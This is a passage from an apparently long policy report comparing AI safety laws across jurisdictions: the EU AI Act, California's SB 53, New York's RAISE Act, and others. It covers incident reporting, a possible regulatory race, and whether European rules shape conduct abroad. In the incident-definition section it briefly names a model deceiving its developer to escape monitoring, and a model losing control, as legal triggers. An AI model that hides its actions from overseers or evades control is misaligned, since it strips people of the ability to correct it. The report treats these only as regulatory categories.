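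CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, also disputes that Europe lacks the legal means, since the Act's rules on systemic risk already apply to foreign developers that sell there. This answers only half of Leicht's argument, because he doesn't deny that the rules exist, and whether the EU would use them against Washington's wishes is a political question. A country can also secure its hospitals while supporting rules on models. Leicht replies that talent, money and credibility are limited, which is true, but much of the defensive work belongs to health and interior ministries that would never have drafted rules for frontier developers.

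By June 2026 he was discussing a more ambitious plan for middle powers to build frontier models together. That would give them their own developers to regulate, but he thought it probably wouldn't happen, according to Reed (2026).

### Governing by experiment

Kratsios and Leicht ask who has the right or the power to set rules. The other objection is that governments may agree on the wrong rules, even if all of them are willing to cooperate. Ben Crum, of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, develops this objection in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, using the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance.

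In this theory, several independent jurisdictions face the same problem, and none knows the best solution. They share some broad goals, such as making AI safe without stifling innovation, but each chooses its own means. They watch each other's efforts and results, copy what seems to work, and revise their own rules. Over time their rules may converge, or remain different where circumstances differ.

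If countries adopt a single standard at the start, they can't learn from comparing different rules in practice. Suppose the EU, Japan and Brazil all want early warning of dangerous AI failures. The EU requires reports only of serious incidents, Japan also asks for reports of near misses, and Brazil relies on user complaints. After two years, they compare what each system caught and what it cost. If Japan's near-miss reports revealed a fault months before it hurt anyone, the EU might copy the rule. Brazil might keep its own system because it has few inspectors to read the reports.

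Crum places this theory and the Brussels effect at different points on one spectrum, and argues that AI is closer to the experimental end. The EU could draw on long experience with privacy when it wrote the GDPR, but AI raises less familiar concerns, including autonomous weapons, mass unemployment and systems that pursue purposes of their own. Companies also have reason to want regulation, because customers may not trust their products without it. Crum therefore expects American and European policy to differ less than their leaders' speeches do.

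The market for AI applications also differs from the market for social networks, which become more useful as more people join and so favour a few giants that run one service worldwide. AI applications have no such advantage, and Crum compares them to plug-ins because a user can replace one model with another. Businesses adapt them to particular customers, and many of the largest buyers are governments that can set their own terms, so AI products are easy to divide by market. Crum may well be right about applications such as hiring tools, but his argument applies much less to the frontier models underneath, which still come from a handful of developers.

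His last reason is that the Act is hard to copy and easy to revise because it leaves so much open. Apart from the bans and some transparency duties, it mostly prescribes procedures, and companies keep considerable freedom if they document and justify their choices. Crum also sees two rival strategies in it, national supervision of most high-risk systems and central supervision of general-purpose models, and thinks one may eventually prevail. The European standards bodies work closely with their counterparts abroad, and the authorities fine a company only after a long exchange with it.

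### When an experiment harms the neighbours

Experiments are a good way to learn as long as the failures are small and stay where they happen. An experiment with weak rules for frontier models may cause failures that are large and spread to other places.

Suppose ten countries host frontier developers, and each country's rules leave a 0.5 percent chance per year that one of its models causes a worldwide disaster. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is

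1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

Now one country tries a lighter approach that raises its own chance to 10 percent. The probability for everyone becomes

1 − 0.995⁹ × 0.90 ≈ 14 percent

The other nine countries face nearly three times the danger without having changed anything. They might learn from the experiment, but they never agreed to take part. They can learn from another country's flawed hiring tools at much less risk.

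One danger of a single standard is that if its drafters overlook something, every country does too. A minimum standard reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, since countries can still experiment with more protection but not with less.

Countries also need some common rules to learn from each other. They cannot compare incident reports if each counts different things, and they learn little from failures that companies never report. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the AI Act and a Californian law on frontier models. It found that the two laws define harms differently and that there was no duty to report near misses. Schwab and colleagues found the same gap in the jurisdictions they studied. Crum's theory therefore supports at least a minimal common standard, with shared definitions, comparable reports and a fixed date for revision.

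### Rules written somewhere else

Many governments have had little part in the learning between equal regulators that Crum describes. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that frameworks such as the AI Act are gaining influence without the participation of most countries in the "Global Majority", their term for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. Critics they cite fear that such rules will clash with these countries' norms and economies, and that local authorities will be unable to enforce them.

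The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 shows how priorities can differ. It groups dangers into four kinds: environmental risks, faults in systems such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment and unequal access, and threats to African values. It does not rank systems from minimal to unacceptable risk, as the Act does. The environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres that strain the water supply. Okolo and Raji connect this emphasis to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil, often by foreign companies. A government that copied the Act's high-risk chapter would get detailed rules on CV screeners but none that address its concerns about water.

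The Council of Europe's treaty on AI had the same weakness. Eleven states from outside the organisation helped negotiate it, according to Schwab and colleagues. Five were Latin American and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, make the more philosophical objection that Bradford mistakes obedience for approval. Meta earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has received more than €2.5 billion in GDPR fines, so it had good reason to comply whatever it thought of European values. Even if a company complied willingly, that would not give the rules authority over people elsewhere, because in their view people subject to public power must authorise it through their own institutions.

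This is a strong objection to the de facto Brussels effect but a weaker one to the de jure effect. If Kenya's parliament debates and adopts a European rule, Kenyans have authorised it, provided their government was free to refuse. Kenya would not be in charge without a common rule either. Okolo and Raji point out that models built abroad, on data that underrepresent the Global Majority, already become de facto standards there, which leaves Kenyans subject to developers' choices they did not vote on.

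The objection about capacity also depends on what a standard contains. Enforcing the whole Act requires inspectors who understand medical devices, credit scoring and policing. A minimum standard for frontier models would mostly burden the few governments that host the developers. Other participating governments would mainly need access to reliable test results and a way to report harm.

### Which objections a narrow minimum would escape

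| Objection | What it is aimed at | Would a narrow minimum escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each country should set its own rules | Any binding minimum | No |
| Caution hands the lead to a rival | Any minimum for frontier models | Only if members can check on each other |
| Compliance burdens ordinary products and small companies | The EU's version | Yes |
| Countries without frontier developers lack leverage | Both | No |
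| Nobody knows the right rules yet | Mainly the EU's version | Largely, if members can add to it and revise it |
| The people affected did not write the rules | Mainly the EU's version | Only if they help to write it |

A narrow minimum would avoid most of the European critics' complaints because it would leave tutoring software and CV screeners to national law. It would also burden few European developers. Schwab and colleagues estimate that even Mistral AI, the best-known of them, has trained no model above California's frontier threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A minimum with that threshold would therefore have covered no European company as of July 2026.

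The same fact makes it harder to persuade the US government to accept the minimum. The AI Act burdens European companies as well as foreign ones, but a standard for frontier models alone would fall almost entirely on American and Chinese developers, and most of the governments asking for it have no such developers. Narrowing the list of duties would not answer Leicht's objection either, because the remaining duties are the ones that developers' home governments have most reason to resist.

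The objection about who writes the rules would still apply, though more subtly, because negotiators who keep the list short have to decide which dangers belong on it. The usual candidates are pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Kenyans have as much reason to fear these as anyone, but a government that cares more about water or jobs may ask why these dangers come first. It might still accept the list if joining also gave it test results, expertise and a vote on later revisions.

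## How far national rules differ, and whether that lowers safety

Advocates and opponents of a minimum standard both tend to assume that national rules on AI models differ widely. Advocates add that the differences make people less safe. Whether they are right depends on the model and on which differences matter, so it helps to follow one model from place to place.

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct it. The total is roughly

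6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, was about this size. By the end of 2026 a model that size is well behind the frontier, although better training methods would make it more capable than Meta's was.

### One model in seven places

The table shows what the developer must do under each place's AI rules if it offers the model there.

| Place | Compute threshold for stricter duties | What the developer must do |
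|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft; also the documentation and copyright duties |
| **California** | 10²⁶ | Nothing under its frontier law |
| **New York** | 10²⁶, from 1 January 2027 | Nothing under its frontier law |
| **South Korea** | 10²⁶, plus two further conditions | Tell users that they are dealing with generative AI and label its output |
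| **Japan** | None | Cooperate with government policy, with no penalty for failing to |
| **United Kingdom** | None | Nothing specific to models |
| **China** | None | Pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before a public launch; obey content rules |

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives the threshold as 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. To reach that threshold, the developer would have to train its model on about 42 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Below it, California encourages developers to report serious incidents but doesn't require them to.

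South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. According to Schwab and colleagues, its implementing decree sets the same compute threshold as California but also tests whether the model is state of the art and how severe its risks are. A model must meet all three conditions. In the EU, compute alone is enough for the presumption of systemic risk.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 looks very weak on paper, but companies may face more pressure than its text implies. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies read ministry guidance as "obey". A 2026 guideline requires anyone who sells generative AI to the Japanese government to have it checked before release and again after a major update. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but developers choose which ones to submit, and the institute has no statutory mandate.

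China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to models of any size. Coringrato (2025), in *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describes them as binding and enforceable, with filing required before deployment. They are stricter than the Act on pre-deployment requirements, since the AI Office doesn't have to approve a model before release. But Coringrato finds that China's approach puts social stability, national security and ideological control first. A model that passes an assessment based on those priorities may still help somebody make a pathogen.

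So the developer must give the EU a full safety assessment but has no obligations to California for the same model. This gap is probably less alarming than it looks, because the most dangerous models are likely to be above both thresholds. Still, California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk, and they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027.

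### A model above every threshold

If the developer's next model takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, SB 53 now applies. Any developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases the model, covering matters such as intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and secures its unreleased models. It must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

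California requires more openness than the EU but less testing. Under SB 53, developers must publish their frameworks, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. The Code of Practice requires them to send the framework to the AI Office and to publish a summary only in some cases. On testing, SB 53 requires developers to explain how they assess danger and then do what they said. It sets no legal standard for how good the assessment has to be, so a developer can reduce its obligations by promising less.

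Nobody routinely checks whether developers comply with California's SB 53. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The group wants a stronger federal law, so it has a reason to stress SB 53's weaknesses, but the duties in the law support its claim. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but developers don't have to let it test their models, whereas the EU's AI Office can test models itself.

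Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that New York's RAISE Act follows California's SB 53 in many respects, with a few important differences. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also creates a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has broad power to write and enforce rules, so New York could tighten its requirements without a new statute.

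South Korea would require the developer to assess and manage the larger model's risks if the model met the other two conditions. But Schwab and colleagues note that the Korean law does not name any catastrophic danger, such as biological weapons or loss of control, and does not create a channel for reporting incidents. The Korean government was consulting on a further rule for these models in the summer of 2026.

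### The threat of a federal override

The two American state laws may not last in their present form. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to pass a law.

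In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would do this. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

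No such federal law was in place in early December 2026. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections to leave the mix of state laws in place, though they think it could lead to a federal standard. A federal law would lower safety only if it required less than the state laws it replaced. Both states can already let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's, provided that the federal rule is about as strict or stricter.

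### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a law like California's. The mapping by Schwab and colleagues is the most detailed account of what they have instead. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, including Kenya, Peru, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU itself. They worked from the original texts and recorded each relevant provision separately. An empty entry means that a completed search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

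The researchers coded four areas, which follow a danger from its first signs to its consequences:

- **Systemic risk assessment:** whether anybody must look for large-scale risks.
- **Evaluation and verification:** whether anybody must test a model or check what its developer claims about it.
- **Prohibitions and monitoring:** what is banned, and who would notice a breach.
- **Serious incident reporting:** who must be told after serious harm.

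Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, but only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of those and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none. Many of the binding provisions have little to do with model developers. Brazil's come from criminal law and from rules for its courts and elections. Britain's twelve are all in two laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models.

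The rules on testing follow the same pattern. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation, six of them binding. Ninety of the 136 allow the party being tested to do the testing itself. Eleven jurisdictions have a safety institute or a similar body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. If the British institute discovered that a model could plan a cyberattack on a hospital, it could publish the result or warn the developer, but could not order the developer to change the model.

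The paper's headline finding is that only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but its chapter on evaluation also lists Article 30 of the Korean law as a binding provision that applies to a model's developer. It is safer to conclude that one or two of the twenty jurisdictions have such a duty, and that the EU's is more specific.

Bans are more common, but few concern the worst dangers. The researchers found one prohibition on helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities. More than half of the bans do not specify who would detect a breach.

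Several countries without much of an AI industry have drafted tougher rules. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would make testing compulsory for developers, but none had passed by the end of July. Brazil's bill has been before its legislature for more than three years, and the Chilean experts the researchers consulted did not expect Chile's bill to advance in its present form. Okolo and Raji counted about thirteen African countries with AI strategies or draft policies in July 2025, but found that standalone legislation was still at an early stage across the continent.

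The mapping leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are, and everything to do with defence. It records what texts require but cannot show whether anybody complies, which is why the Japanese expert's remark about guidance matters. The number of provisions is a poor guide to their strength, since ten vague recommendations add more to the total than one strict article. The researchers also based their four areas partly on the AI Act, as they acknowledge, so the Act was bound to score well. Because the mapping covers a single point in time, it cannot show whether rules were getting looser or tighter.

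### What counts as an incident

Other countries benefit from early warnings only if developers have to give them. California and the EU both require incident reports, but they define incidents so differently that an event can be reportable in one and not the other.

The Act's definition covers most of the harms for which the Code sets deadlines, such as a death, serious harm to health or the lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, but not the theft of a model's parameters by itself. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

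- theft of a frontier model's parameters, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident
- loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

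The table applies both definitions to some invented cases.

| Event | Serious incident under the Act? | Critical safety incident under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a model to disable a power grid for good; nobody is hurt and the damage is $200 million | Yes | No |
| Thieves copy a model's parameters and have not yet used them | No, though signatories of the Code must report it within five days | No |
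| A model in ordinary use hides its actions from its developer's monitors, which materially raises catastrophic risk | No, unless harm follows | Yes |
| A developer loses control of a model, and one person suffers a minor injury | Probably not | Yes |
| A model gives a user expert help with a pathogen; no attack is known | No | No |

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, compared the two laws in more detail. They drew up eight questions for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, such as whether the harm is irreversible and whether it can spread across borders. They applied the questions to ten incidents, nearly all real, and found that five needed escalation, two needed an alert and three needed no international response.

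The exercise exposed a weakness that the laws share. Both mostly wait for harm, but a developer often sees the danger and never learns of the harm. It may notice that its model has helped a stranger with a nerve agent and have no idea what the stranger did next. The authors prefer the approach of the World Health Organization, whose members must report any case of smallpox at once, however few people are ill. In their reading, the Californian clause on deceptive models is the only trigger in either law that clearly works this way. (They quote a slightly wider Californian definition, which also covers property damage. It appears to come from the chapter on employees' reports and not from the one that binds developers.)

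Gomez and colleagues also found that neither law adds small harms together. At the peak, xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. Each image might count as a moderate harm, but no rule requires the developer to treat them as one very large incident. Such a rule would have a precedent in the EU, which already requires banks to combine computer failures that have the same cause.

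They find SB 53's numerical thresholds easy to apply but so high that a cyberattack on 10,000 people might not count. The EU's wording could cover that attack, but they object that developers can't tell from their own data when harm to somebody's health becomes "serious".

Ten incidents are a small sample, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The authors were also testing their own framework, so their criticism of the laws rests largely on a close reading of the texts. Schwab, who led the mapping of twenty jurisdictions, also co-wrote this paper, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. Still, the wording of the laws, which anyone can check, supports the main point.

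*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that, as of May 2026, only a handful of jurisdictions required or even encouraged reports of AI incidents. This slightly overstates how rare such rules are, since Schwab and colleagues list a few narrow duties, such as a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with their own AI. But among their twenty jurisdictions, they found no binding reporting duty on developers outside the EU.

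### Duplicate forms and missing duties

Companies often complain about differences that have little to do with safety. Suppose a developer loses control of a model and somebody dies. The developer would have to report to New York within 72 hours, to the AI Office within 10 days if it has signed the Code, and to California within 15 days. If more people are in imminent danger, both states also require it to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A single thorough report on the third day would meet the three longer deadlines, although somebody would have to copy it into three forms. That is a minor burden for a company worth billions. It could do some harm if it takes engineers away from containing the model, but a common form would solve that without changing what the laws require.

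*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, treats the 72-hour rule as another state standard in tension with the federal government's wish to avoid a patchwork of state rules. That is a fair complaint about cost, but the stricter deadline improves safety because it makes the warning come sooner.

Other differences leave people less protected. If the developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 model never offers it in the EU, no law in the table makes the developer test it for catastrophic risks. California requires the developer of the larger model to follow its own published framework even if it stays out of the EU, but nobody checks the quality of its tests. These gaps matter only for companies that avoid Europe or behave differently outside it.

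A less obvious gap arises when information is split between authorities. If three developers discover the same flaw and each reports it to a different government, nobody sees the pattern. SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign authorities. New York may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include the AI Office. Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of their twenty jurisdictions responsible for combining reports from different developers. A common standard would help close this gap even if every national law were already strict.

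But some of the worst gaps are shared across jurisdictions, which is a reason to improve the rules more than to make them uniform. California and the EU, like other places, impose no general duty to report near misses. The Code of Practice recognises near misses, but lets the developer judge whether one undermines its case that the model is safe. If every country copied the EU's or California's incident rules, developers would still have no general duty to report that a model had helped a user with a pathogen when no harm resulted.

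### Signs of loosening

Gaps like these could persist simply because governments have been slow to close them. The theory of a regulatory race is the stronger claim that governments weaken their rules, or refuse to adopt any, because they fear falling behind other countries.

The best evidence that competition weakens safety rules comes from the United States. In January 2025 the Trump administration replaced the previous president's order on AI safety with one that Coringrato describes as focused on speeding up innovation and reducing regulatory burdens. The old order had required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and share the results of their safety tests. The administration dropped that duty on frontier developers and was open about wanting to stay ahead. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* likewise finds that the federal debate has stalled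 partly over competitiveness.

Canada is a milder example. An expert there who spoke to Schwab and colleagues did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority was to turn research into business. The motive the expert described is the one the theory predicts, although this is one person's opinion and Canada has since called for an international body to test models.

The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules is weaker evidence. The EU blamed late technical standards and slow national authorities, and both were real problems. Concern about competitiveness may also have played a part, since Draghi and others had been pressing the EU about it and governments seldom admit to giving way. But the delay concerns products such as hiring tools and medical devices. If fear of American laboratories had been the main cause, lawmakers would have had more reason to relax the duties on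 frontier models. They left those duties and the 10^25 threshold in place, and the Commission's power to fine took effect on schedule.

The Omnibus did make one change that could weaken the rules on models. Schwab and colleagues report that it removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice "general validity", which might have extended the Code to companies that never signed it, such as Meta. The stated reason was that codes have limited legal effect, not competition, though a company that had refused to sign would have welcomed the change.

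The American state laws also became weaker before they were adopted. SB 53 followed a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, because she thought it was not specific enough. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the resulting law narrower and less punitive than the bill legislators first passed.

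New York's move towards California's level could be read as the start of a race between states, or equally as an attempt to spare companies two sets of definitions. Not every change softened the bill. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that an earlier version tied incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, whereas the final law uses California's lower figure of more than 50. The final law also kept the short deadline.

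### Signs of tightening

Two American states that had no law on catastrophic AI risks now have one each, even if the bills were weakened before they passed. South Korea's law also took effect in 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August. A simple race to the bottom would not produce these new laws and powers.

California's law is the hardest for the theory to explain. Many of the leading American developers are based there, so the state has more tax revenue and jobs to lose than almost anywhere else. It was still the first state to act, though it should have been the last if competition decided everything. New York followed even after the president had threatened legal challenges to such laws.

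A supporter of the theory could reasonably reply that SB 53 places little burden on the big developers. According to its preamble, they were already publishing safety frameworks, so the law mainly makes an existing practice mandatory. This is still useful, because a company under pressure from a rival can no longer quietly drop the practice. But the law doesn't show what a state would do if a safety duty delayed its developers by six months or made them lose a lead over China.

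Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil fit the theory better. They have drafted some of the broadest bills and have comparatively little AI industry to protect, a pattern Schwab and colleagues call an inverse relation between ambition and industry. But bills take little effort to write, and a government with no developer at home may simply care more about harm than about profits.

The record looks more like what scholars of environmental law call regulatory chill than a race to the bottom. Worry about competitors discourages governments from imposing expensive duties, but they still impose cheap ones and keep most existing ones. The US federal government is the exception, and an important one because of the companies it could regulate. Regulatory chill is enough to lower safety, since a test that nobody requires may never happen. An agreement would have to stop governments if they were repealing their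 rules, but if they are only hesitating, it may be enough to get several of them to act at once.

### What would show a race

Counting laws won't show whether countries influence each other's rules, because two countries can each adopt weak rules independently. Better evidence would be one government dropping a duty, a rival dropping a similar one within a year or two, and the rival's ministers or officials giving the first country's decision as a reason. The evidence would be stronger still if a developer had threatened to move its research or delay a launch just before the change.

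The effect on safety also depends on which duties a government removes. Merging three reporting forms simplifies paperwork, but dropping outside testing, protection against theft or the power to withdraw a model gives up some safety. Researchers could compare the duties removed in places that host frontier developers with those removed in similar places that don't, since only the hosts have a lead to protect.

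It will sometimes be hard to tell whether a regulator loosened a rule under pressure or for technical reasons. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 next year, the developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 model would escape the strict duties, and critics would say that the EU had copied California under pressure. Yet the drafters of the Code's safety chapter had already asked the Commission to consider a higher threshold, for credible technical reasons. One way to tell would be to check whether the Commission replaced the lower threshold with another safeguard, such as a test for dangerous capabilities in smaller models.

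Even proof of a race would not show that safety had fallen. Someone would have to measure how many days developers spend testing a model before release, how often outsiders take part, and how many dangerous models are released anyway. If those figures got worse at the same companies after a rule was removed, there would be a strong case that removing it had lowered safety.

Some of the data may soon exist. The mapping's records are still being revised, so a second snapshot in 2027 could show which way the twenty jurisdictions are moving. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether incident rules exist, whether they cover near misses, and whether authorities have published records of the incidents they handled. Such records are harder to fake than a strategy document. California's Office of Emergency Services must start producing annual summaries of the incidents it reviews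 from 1 January 2027, and New York's new office follows a year later.

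## Whether European rules change conduct outside Europe

The gaps between national laws would matter much less if developers followed the European rules everywhere and other legislatures copied them, as supporters of the market route hope. The evidence is limited because the EU could not fine model providers until August 2026, and most of the high-risk rules won't apply until December 2027. So far, many companies mention the Act, few countries have copied it, and it is hard to find a company that changed its behaviour outside Europe because of it.

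### Companies that cite the Act

In July 2026, Hajdari reported for Euronews that nearly half the companies citing the Act in their governance disclosures "have no legal obligation to follow it" (*How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo*). The figure comes from an analysis by the Thomson Reuters Foundation.

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies around the world, selected to favour large ones and industries in which AI poses more risk to workers. A language model read each company's public documents, such as annual reports and AI policies, and recorded only what they explicitly stated. Analysts spot-checked at least 10 percent of the sample, and companies could correct their entries.

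Only 13 percent of the companies said that they followed a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53 percent cited the EU AI Act, far ahead of the 12 percent that cited the framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Hajdari adds that 47 percent of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. The number of companies behind the headline is therefore about

2,972 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

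The 96 companies are 3 percent of the sample, and about a third of them are American. At most 676 companies in the sample are from the EU, so at least 16 percent of the EU companies cite the Act, compared with at most about 4 percent of the others.

The claim that these 96 companies have no legal duty is also doubtful. The analysis classified companies by headquarters, but the Act covers any company that sells an AI system in the EU, as Hajdari's article explains. Nearly 40 percent of the non-EU companies citing the Act are in information technology, and many of them probably have European customers. Privacy Laws & Business distinguishes this legal reach over foreign companies from their voluntary use of European rules elsewhere. Only voluntary use would protect someone in Nairobi from a badly tested product.

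Companies beyond the Act's reach may have commercial reasons to cite it. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) studied how the Act affects organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, and found that pressure can come through contracts, access to European business and reputation as well as the law. A Kenyan software company that wants to supply a European bank may have to show how it tests its product and who oversees it. It can do that for the version the bank buys without changing anything for its Kenyan customers.

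A citation is also weak evidence of what a company does. In the full sample, 72 percent of companies reported no AI impact assessment of any kind, and only 12.4 percent reported a policy to ensure human oversight of their AI systems. According to Hajdari, non-EU companies that cite the Act score better than EU companies on strategy and board oversight, but companies that write thorough reports are also more likely to name a law in them. The data come from a single pilot year, so they cannot show whether any company behaved differently before it cited the Act.

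### Evidence of changed conduct

*Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect* (Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter, 2026) reports on a smaller survey, conducted with a German industrial association, of 40 companies. More than 70 percent said they often or always had to follow EU product safety rules when selling outside the EU. Fewer said the same about EU rules on AI and cybersecurity in their production outside the EU. Thirteen companies said they always or frequently had to follow these rules, 19 said rarely or never, and the rest didn't know or didn't answer.

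In a survey of forty companies, 70 percent considered it a disadvantage to follow EU product rules abroad, mostly because of the cost. Companies with this view will probably follow the rules only within the EU when a separate version for other markets is cheap to make. But forty companies are too few for firm conclusions, the question combined AI with cybersecurity, and the companies answered before having to comply with the high-risk rules.

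For frontier models, the best evidence would be a developer that changed a model or a safety practice worldwide because of the Act. No well-documented case has emerged. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the Code of Practice existed, so signing it doesn't by itself show that they changed anything. Compliance has been incomplete even in Europe. Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* reports that some companies published only a paragraph or two about their training data, far less than the Act requires. The Commission did not yet have the power to fine them.

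Some companies have withheld products from Europe, but the best-known cases mainly concerned laws other than the AI Act. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU because of uncertainty over privacy law, and Apple delayed Apple Intelligence there, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms. In the survey the FII Institute cites, 60 percent of technology firms reported delayed access to frontier models, but that result doesn't show which law, if any, caused the delays.

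Some American firms responded to earlier EU laws, such as the Digital Services Act, by redesigning only their European services, according to The Brussels Times. AI safeguards can also vary by country. In January 2026, after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, X said it had stopped all users of the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. But it blocked the generation of such images only where they are illegal.

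### The same model with different paperwork

Christoph gave a reason in 2026 why AI companies may find it easy to treat markets differently. As Schwab and colleagues summarise it, companies complied with the GDPR by rebuilding the systems they use to collect, store and process personal data, and then it made no economic sense to maintain a weaker system for other countries. Under the AI Act, however, a company can build the model once, which is the expensive part, then leave it unchanged and add risk assessments and disclosures for European customers.

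Suppose it would cost the Singaporean company €100,000 a year to give its Indonesian customers the same risk file, instructions and bias reports as its German ones, and €10,000 a year to give them a thinner set. The Indonesian customers won't pay extra for the full set, so the company saves €90,000 a year by keeping two sets of documents, even if the software is identical.

This argument applies well to documents but less well to the other requirements in Articles 9 to 15. If the company discovers that its tool marks down women and retrains it, it will probably sell the corrected tool in Indonesia too. But if it has trained a separate model on Indonesian CVs, the Act does not require it to check that model for the same fault.

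Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, which may themselves have to change, and Iradukunda says that all of the Code's safety measures apply to the model. The table shows how easily a developer could limit some of the European duties and safeguards to Europe.

| Measure | Could the developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Only by training a second model |
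| Leaving out works whose publishers have opted out | Only by training a second model |
| Protecting the parameters from theft | No, because a thief could take them from any server |
| Teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, by further training a version for other markets |
| Testing before release | Partly, by launching elsewhere before the European assessment is complete |
| Filtering answers and monitoring users | Yes, by the user's location |
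| Reporting to the AI Office | Yes |

Developers can't easily follow the duty on copyright opt-outs in only one market. If a developer leaves out a French newspaper's archive to comply, its American users also get a model trained without that archive. The duty is legally contested, however. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) explains that training normally falls under the copyright law of the country where it happens, whereas the Act applies to any model offered in the EU and is meant to cover training done elsewhere.

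Iradukunda's claim is too strong, because the Code lets developers choose among safeguards. A developer that filters the model's answers instead of its training data could comply by filtering only in Europe, leaving Brazil unprotected. No European rule would prevent this, though the developer would probably avoid it to protect its reputation.

Christoph's exception holds only if the EU's requirements also come early enough to shape development. The Code's early deadline for a framework helps, but the Code sets no limits on risk, so a developer planning a training run can't know which test results would oblige it to change the model.

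### Which countries have copied the Act

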